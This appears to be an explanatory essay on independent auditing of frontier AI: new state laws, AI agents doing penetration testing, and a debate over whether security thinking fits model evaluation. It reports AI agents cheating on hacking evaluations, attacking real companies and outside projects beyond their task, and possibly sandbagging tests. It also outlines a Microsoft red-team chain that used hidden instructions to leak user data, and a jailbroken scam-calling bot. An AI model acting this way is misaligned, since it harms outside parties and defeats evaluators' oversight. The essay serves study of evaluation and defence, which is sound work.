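In January 2026 a former policy chief at OpenAI launched AVERI, a non-profit that calls for independent audits of frontier developers. Its paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), proposes private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework" and governments need not supply all the technical expertise. Altiorem's summary of the proposal, *Frontier AI auditing*, lists accreditation for the auditors among the recommendations. An "auditor of auditors" would supervise them, like the American board that inspects accounting firms. Fortune (2026) reports that one obstacle is finding enough qualified people.

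American states have started to turn such ideas into law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the measures they passed in 2026:

| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year |
| California | Sets up a process for recognising independent verification organisations, and a register of AI auditors |
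| Virginia | Orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027 |

California's governor signed its two laws on 9 September. One law requires the state to create the register by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered audits from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The other creates a voluntary scheme, with expertise requirements, that starts in January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office. An April draft of the register bill in LegiList dealt with auditors whom the audited company had employed in the previous 12 months. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

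A "covered" audit in California assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer followed its testing procedure without attacking the model. This check is useful because even a good procedure fails if staff ignore it, but it is closer to an accountant's work than a pentester's.

A federal system may follow under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would set national standards for independent audits, with requirements that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews at the federal level too (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

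Accreditation alone wouldn't stop a developer from hiring the most lenient auditor on the list. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants a clearinghouse that would handle funding as well as accreditation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues instead for compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. This gives insurers a strong incentive to judge risk accurately for ordinary harms such as a hospital break-in, but a weaker one for catastrophes, because the policy limit caps their losses.

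The Transparency Coalition hopes that auditors will protect their reputations as accounting firms do, and points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Andersen approved the accounts even though it had a reputation to protect, so the example also supports the case for supervising auditors.

The hardest problem is deciding what a competent evaluator should be able to do. The NCSC can require a professional title because pentesters broadly agree on what a sound network test involves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. A practical exam could give candidates a model with a known weakness to find, but examiners would have to replace the model often to keep up with new releases.

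### Agents that do the pentester's work

In the 2025 comparison of AI agents with professionals, ten human testers and several agents looked for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, the researchers' own ARTEMIS, beat nine of the ten people. Its nine valid findings made up 82% of its submissions. One version cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. But ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the people did and struggled with programs that require a graphical interface.

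Agents have improved a good deal since then. At the study's hourly rate, the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into Zero Energy would buy less than three hours of a professional's time. Nobody was defending the range and the model had only one objective, but this kind of sustained, original attack used to be work for the most experienced testers.

Success in contests and on practice machines is now weaker evidence of a beginner's skill, because an agent can solve many of the challenges. OffSec bans automatic exploitation tools and AI chatbots from its OSCP+ exam, and treats chatbot use as outside help, so the exam still tests what the person can do. But an employer whose testers use agents every day also needs to know whether a candidate can direct an agent and recognise its false alarms, which the exam doesn't measure.

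The effect on jobs is harder to judge. The 2025 study cites a worldwide shortage of nearly four million security workers, but that figure covers the whole profession and predates the strongest agents. Employers were still advertising for offensive security engineers in 2026. Beginners' jobs are probably most at risk, because scanning, checking known flaws and retesting repairs are among the easiest tasks to hand to an agent. Beginners also learn by doing this work, so a consultancy that automates all of it may later run short of people qualified to lead a test.

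Model testing is also becoming more automated. Eleven of 15 red teamers in Ren and colleagues' study had high hopes for automated tools but avoided the existing ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their work. A year later AISI was hiring people to build such tools. METR expects to replace its main measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, because the best models are close to its upper limit. Evaluators there will spend more time designing new measurements.

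CHECK gives human testers' jobs some protection because only registered people may belong to a test team, and one of them must answer for the team's conduct. An agent would presumably count as a tool, and the firm must describe its tools to the client in advance so that the client understands they are safe and come from trusted sources. After Mythos 5's attack on an outside software project in July, a team leader would find it hard to give that assurance about an agent with an open internet connection.

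## Where the security mindset helps and where it misleads

Pentesters who move into model evaluation bring a way of thinking often called the security mindset. AI researchers have argued since at least 2017 about how far it applies to their field. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of evaluation.

### The habit of asking how things fail

The best-known description is *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008), in which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm. It contained no ants, only a card to fill in with an address and mail to the company, which would then send some. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card.

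Schneier's other example is a student who collected her car from a garage by giving only her last name. Most owners would be pleased with the quick service, but someone with the security mindset would wonder who else could collect a car that way. Schneier says engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

Several readers objected that good engineers plan for failure too. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security people plan for somebody who is looking for the weak point. It isn't obvious whether a badly behaved model is more like an accident or an attacker, and much of the later argument about AI depends on the answer.

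### Yudkowsky's case for fewer assumptions

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and argues that advanced AI is very likely to end humanity. Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer who fears that someone will steal the password file might hide it, encrypt it, and then hide the key. But a computer that can decrypt the file to check a password might be tricked into decrypting it for a thief. Using seven keys stored in seven places adds little, because a thief who can read the disk can probably read them all.

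The harder skill is to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on keeping the file secret. The computer can store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that it can compare with what a user types but can't turn back into the password. A thief who reads the file still doesn't have anything the computer will accept.

Yudkowsky also argues that the difficulty of security comes from selection for bad inputs rather than from hostility. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program might still find one, because the attacker is selecting for bad inputs. A training process could do the same without malice.

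Security people also dislike failures that seem harmless. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a response to Schneier from Princeton's research centre CITP, discusses companies that sent emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies, including bounced messages containing bank statements. AISI had a similar warning in July 2026, when it reported cheating in its hacking evaluations days before its agents began acting against real people.

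Yudkowsky recommends letting an AI system use only abilities an operator has approved, so that its safety doesn't depend on somebody noticing trouble and pressing a stop button in time. The summer's incidents support this advice for the software and networks around a model. An agent with no passwords for outside systems and no route to them is safer whatever it is inclined to do.

The advice is much harder to follow inside the model. Programmers can rely on good hash functions because cryptographers have spent decades attacking them, but nobody has a comparable component that guarantees a model's conduct, so developers have to train the model and then test it. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky accepts that the builders of a very novel system have to invent best practices because none exist yet.

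Yudkowsky also wants one main defence that nobody can get past, with weaker ones only as backup. Developers don't have such a defence against misuse, so they combine refusals, filters and account checks. This is sensible for a model that already exists, but Yudkowsky would probably call it a poor basis for building a much more dangerous one.

### Pope's reply

Alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) that machine learning is too unlike computer security for intuitions from one to be much use in the other.

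Some of his evidence is that language models still work after crude changes to their internals. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance. They can also train two copies of a model on different tasks, add both sets of weight changes to the original, and get one model that is good at both tasks. By contrast, swapping the steps of an encryption scheme would usually produce nonsense or a security hole.

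These results are a good reason not to assume that every careless change to a model is disastrous. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, whose argument concerns changes selected for their bad effects. A model can tolerate a lot of random damage and still be easy to fool deliberately. Image classifiers, for example, often cope with random specks on a photograph, yet adversarial images fool them.

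Pope's stronger argument is that nobody attacks the training process. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will block almost none once attackers adapt to it. But a training method that produces a model with good values 99% of the time won't get worse with use, because no intelligent opponent is studying it. Pope accepts that users attack models after release, but points out that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself.

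A 99% success rate may be less reassuring than it sounds. If developers used the method on 69 models, there would be an even chance that at least one had bad values, and every copy of that model would share them. Pope expects that developers could close most of the gap, for example by training several versions and having them check one another. Checking works best if the versions fail independently, but Pope also argues that similarly trained models turn out much alike inside. If so, the versions may share a flaw.

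Training can also go wrong without an opponent. Google accidentally applied a penalty that trained a model to write less about its shortcuts without taking fewer of them. This is the kind of selection Yudkowsky had in mind.

One commenter told Pope that computer security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that an intelligent model does the same. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't think back. He agreed that anyone who had already created a misaligned model would need the security mindset. The commenter thought they still disagreed about how many ways of training a model lead to a misaligned one.

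Evaluators can do a lot of their work without settling that question. They receive a finished model and don't know what its training has produced, so they have to allow for one that responds strategically to being tested, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Pope's argument is more useful to the people who design the training.

Pope also notes that security testers usually know when they have broken something, whereas alignment researchers often can't agree on whether they have. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for making people happy, as judged by their faces and voices. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but thinks the objection relies on hard-to-test beliefs about powerful minds. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make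 a related complaint about a book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, which they find full of parables and analogies instead of evidence. They were answering critics of their own work, so they are hardly neutral.

Evaluators have more evidence than they did in 2023, because they can now see what agents do on real networks. But Pope's point still applies to explanations of that behavior. Nobody disputed that Claude models had broken into real companies, yet Anthropic changed its account of the cause within two months.

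### How alike are the two fields?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of security red-teaming and that the two should merge. They cite a literature review that found little overlap between the fields. None of its 69 papers on security red teams described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported agreeing terms beforehand, scanning the system or looking for ordinary software flaws. A criminal will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, so each kind of team would miss some of what a criminal might find. Sinha and colleagues also point out that security testing has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

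Sinha and colleagues discuss the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties. Supporters of this view also think security's procedures would impose the wrong structure while AI is changing so fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't distinguish between an "AI problem" and a "software problem". This reply is convincing for attacks on AI products, but it is less relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations, where nobody is attacking the model and evaluators want to know what it could do to others.

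Three people behind that proposal had earlier helped write the paper by Feffer and colleagues, so the merger may partly be a response to the disorder they found in 2024. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Some had a specific goal, such as finding risks to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, although developers had hoped that a broad goal would produce varied attacks. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour.

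Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more than they disclose. They propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, such as which version is under test, what counts as success, and whether the testers' resources match the attacker's. A pentester would recognise most of these questions from a scope or rules of engagement, which supports borrowing from penetration testing.

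Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teams borrowed the wrong part of military red teaming, playing the enemy instead of challenging plans. As an example of the latter, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions after failing to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Most AI red teams test a system that already exists. Majumdar and colleagues want them to start when somebody first proposes a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the system is retired.

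This is a fair criticism of developers, who are there from the beginning. Outside evaluators, like pentesters, usually arrive after the developer has made the early decisions, and they can't be blamed for testing what they are given. Majumdar and colleagues also admit that security practices may not transfer well, because models behave probabilistically and their effects depend on the people around them.

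*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) separates security from safety, a distinction that the term "red-teaming" often blurs. Security work protects a system from hostile people and conditions around it, while safety work examines the harm the system itself could do. Testing an email assistant against hidden instructions is mainly security work, so Sinha and colleagues' position fits it well. Measuring whether a model can break into a hospital is safety work, even though the task is hacking. The paper warns that borrowed security terms can give false assurance unless someone has done work as rigorous as the terms imply.

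### Microsoft's eight lessons

Microsoft's AI red team does both kinds of work. Founded in 2018, the team at first looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. By October 2024 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work, and most would be familiar to a pentester.

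| Microsoft's lesson | What a pentester would make of it |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can do and where people use it | Familiar. Threat modelling also starts from what an attacker could gain. |
| Attackers don't need advanced mathematics to break an AI system | Familiar. Stolen passwords are often easier than clever exploits. |
| Red-teaming is different from running safety benchmarks | Familiar. A scanner also finds only the flaws somebody has catalogued. |
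| Automation helps testers cover more of the risks | Familiar, except that testers also use it to estimate how often a failure occurs. |
| People remain crucial | Partly new. Some answers need a doctor, a speaker of another language or somebody with emotional intelligence to judge them. |
| Harmful content is widespread but hard to measure | Mostly new. People may disagree about whether an answer is harmful at all. |
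| Language models worsen old security risks and add new ones | Half familiar. The old risks include outdated components and poor encryption. |
| The work of securing AI will never be complete | Familiar. The aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. |

Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast harmful content with traditional security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and rate fairly easily. They are still fairly optimistic about attacks that use hidden instructions. They expect these attacks to become like the buffer overflow, a common software flaw of the early 2000s that programmers have largely contained but never eliminated.

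### Habits worth keeping

Distrust of stated assumptions is probably the most useful habit a pentester can bring to model evaluation. Suppose Larkfield delivers Heron 3 to Quay Street and says it has trained out the model's refusals. A suspicious evaluator would first ask Heron 3 for a few things that models normally refuse. If it still declines some of them, Quay Street needs a different version before starting Part A.

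The drawback is that there is always another assumption to check, and Quay Street has only 20 business days. It can start with the assumptions that would reverse the release decision if they were false. Yudkowsky similarly suggests writing down the facts that a safety claim depends on, then asking whether you actually believe them.

Pentesters also try simple attacks before clever ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 fraudulent web pages that may have fooled an automated detector, most of which used basic tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. Security researchers sometimes forget how well simple attacks work. James Mickens, in a passage Schneier quotes in *Mickens on Security*, mocks the elaborate plots in security papers and offers a simpler threat model, in which "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad". Against not-Mossad, he argues, a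 good password and some care with email are probably enough.

Simple attacks become less informative as models improve. They are still worth trying first because they take little effort and most criminals will start with them. But a developer that expects a state to attack its model also needs to test the attacks a state would use.

The third habit is examining the whole system. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to make an application reveal the names of its internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the application would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. Running the script gave them users' private data. A test of the model alone would have found some odd replies but not the data leak.

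The objection to testing a "whole system" is that it has no obvious boundary, especially if it includes the company's incentives and the public's behaviour, as Majumdar and colleagues want. Evaluators also can't test a model in every product that uses it, so companies that build on it have to test their own additions.

### Habits that can mislead

Pentesters expect a hostile outsider, but many of the people a chatbot harms have no hostile intent. Microsoft's testers played users who had lost a relative or were thinking of hurting themselves, and watched how a chatbot responded over several turns. Such a conversation can go badly without anyone breaking a safeguard. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when an attacker has worked to extract it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that red-teaming's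 adversarial origins have led people to see harm as something enemies impose, and to overlook the everyday vulnerabilities of different users.

The best defence of the security mindset is that attackers quickly find rare failures, some of which would eventually reach ordinary users too. The method also needs little adjustment to cover those users. Microsoft's template for describing an attack has an "actor" field, where testers can enter a scammer or a typical user.

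A model that oversteps its task, as Claude did when it attacked real companies during hacking exercises, is harder to fit into the security mindset. Sinha and colleagues compare a misaligned model to an insider threat, meaning an employee who harms the company. In 2025 they thought such systems appeared to pose very little risk, but the incidents of 2026 have made that judgement out of date. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic found no aim in its models beyond finishing the exercise, whereas a disloyal employee usually has a grudge or has been bribed. But the usual precautions against insiders, such as limited permissions and good logs, don't depend on the motive.

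Another risky habit is treating a single failure as conclusive. To look for bias, Microsoft's testers asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They could have concluded almost nothing from one picture of a male boss, so they generated 50 pictures for each prompt and labelled the people by hand. *AVISE* (2026), which describes a framework for testing AI security, cites research finding that most tools for language models still treat each run as an isolated event.

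A single break is strong evidence against a claim that something can't happen. Yudkowsky gives the example of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole. A crash may be harmless, but it proves that the system doesn't work as its developers believed. One successful escape from a sandbox similarly refutes a claim that the sandbox is sealed, though evaluators would need many more runs to estimate how often a model will try to escape.

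Finally, pentesters look for a faulty part, and Microsoft's template also has a space for the "weakness" behind each failure. In the five cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, only the video application's weakness, an outdated component, is something a programmer could find and replace. In three of the others, the listed weakness is insufficient or improper safety training, and in the fourth it is "model bias".

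One of those three was an automated telephone scammer. The testers jailbroke a language model, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. Better safety training might make the model refuse, but the underlying skill is talking persuasively, which a charity would also want from an automated fundraiser. Recording that skill as a defect would wrongly suggest that someone could remove it without losing something useful.

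Looking for a faulty part in the model can still help, as it did when OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" pattern behind emergent misalignment. If evaluators find no such part, they can ask a broader question, proposed by Majumdar and colleagues, about what the developer did or failed to do that could lead to failure in real conditions. For the scammer, the answer might be that anyone could open an account and place a thousand calls a day, which the developer can fix without changing the model.
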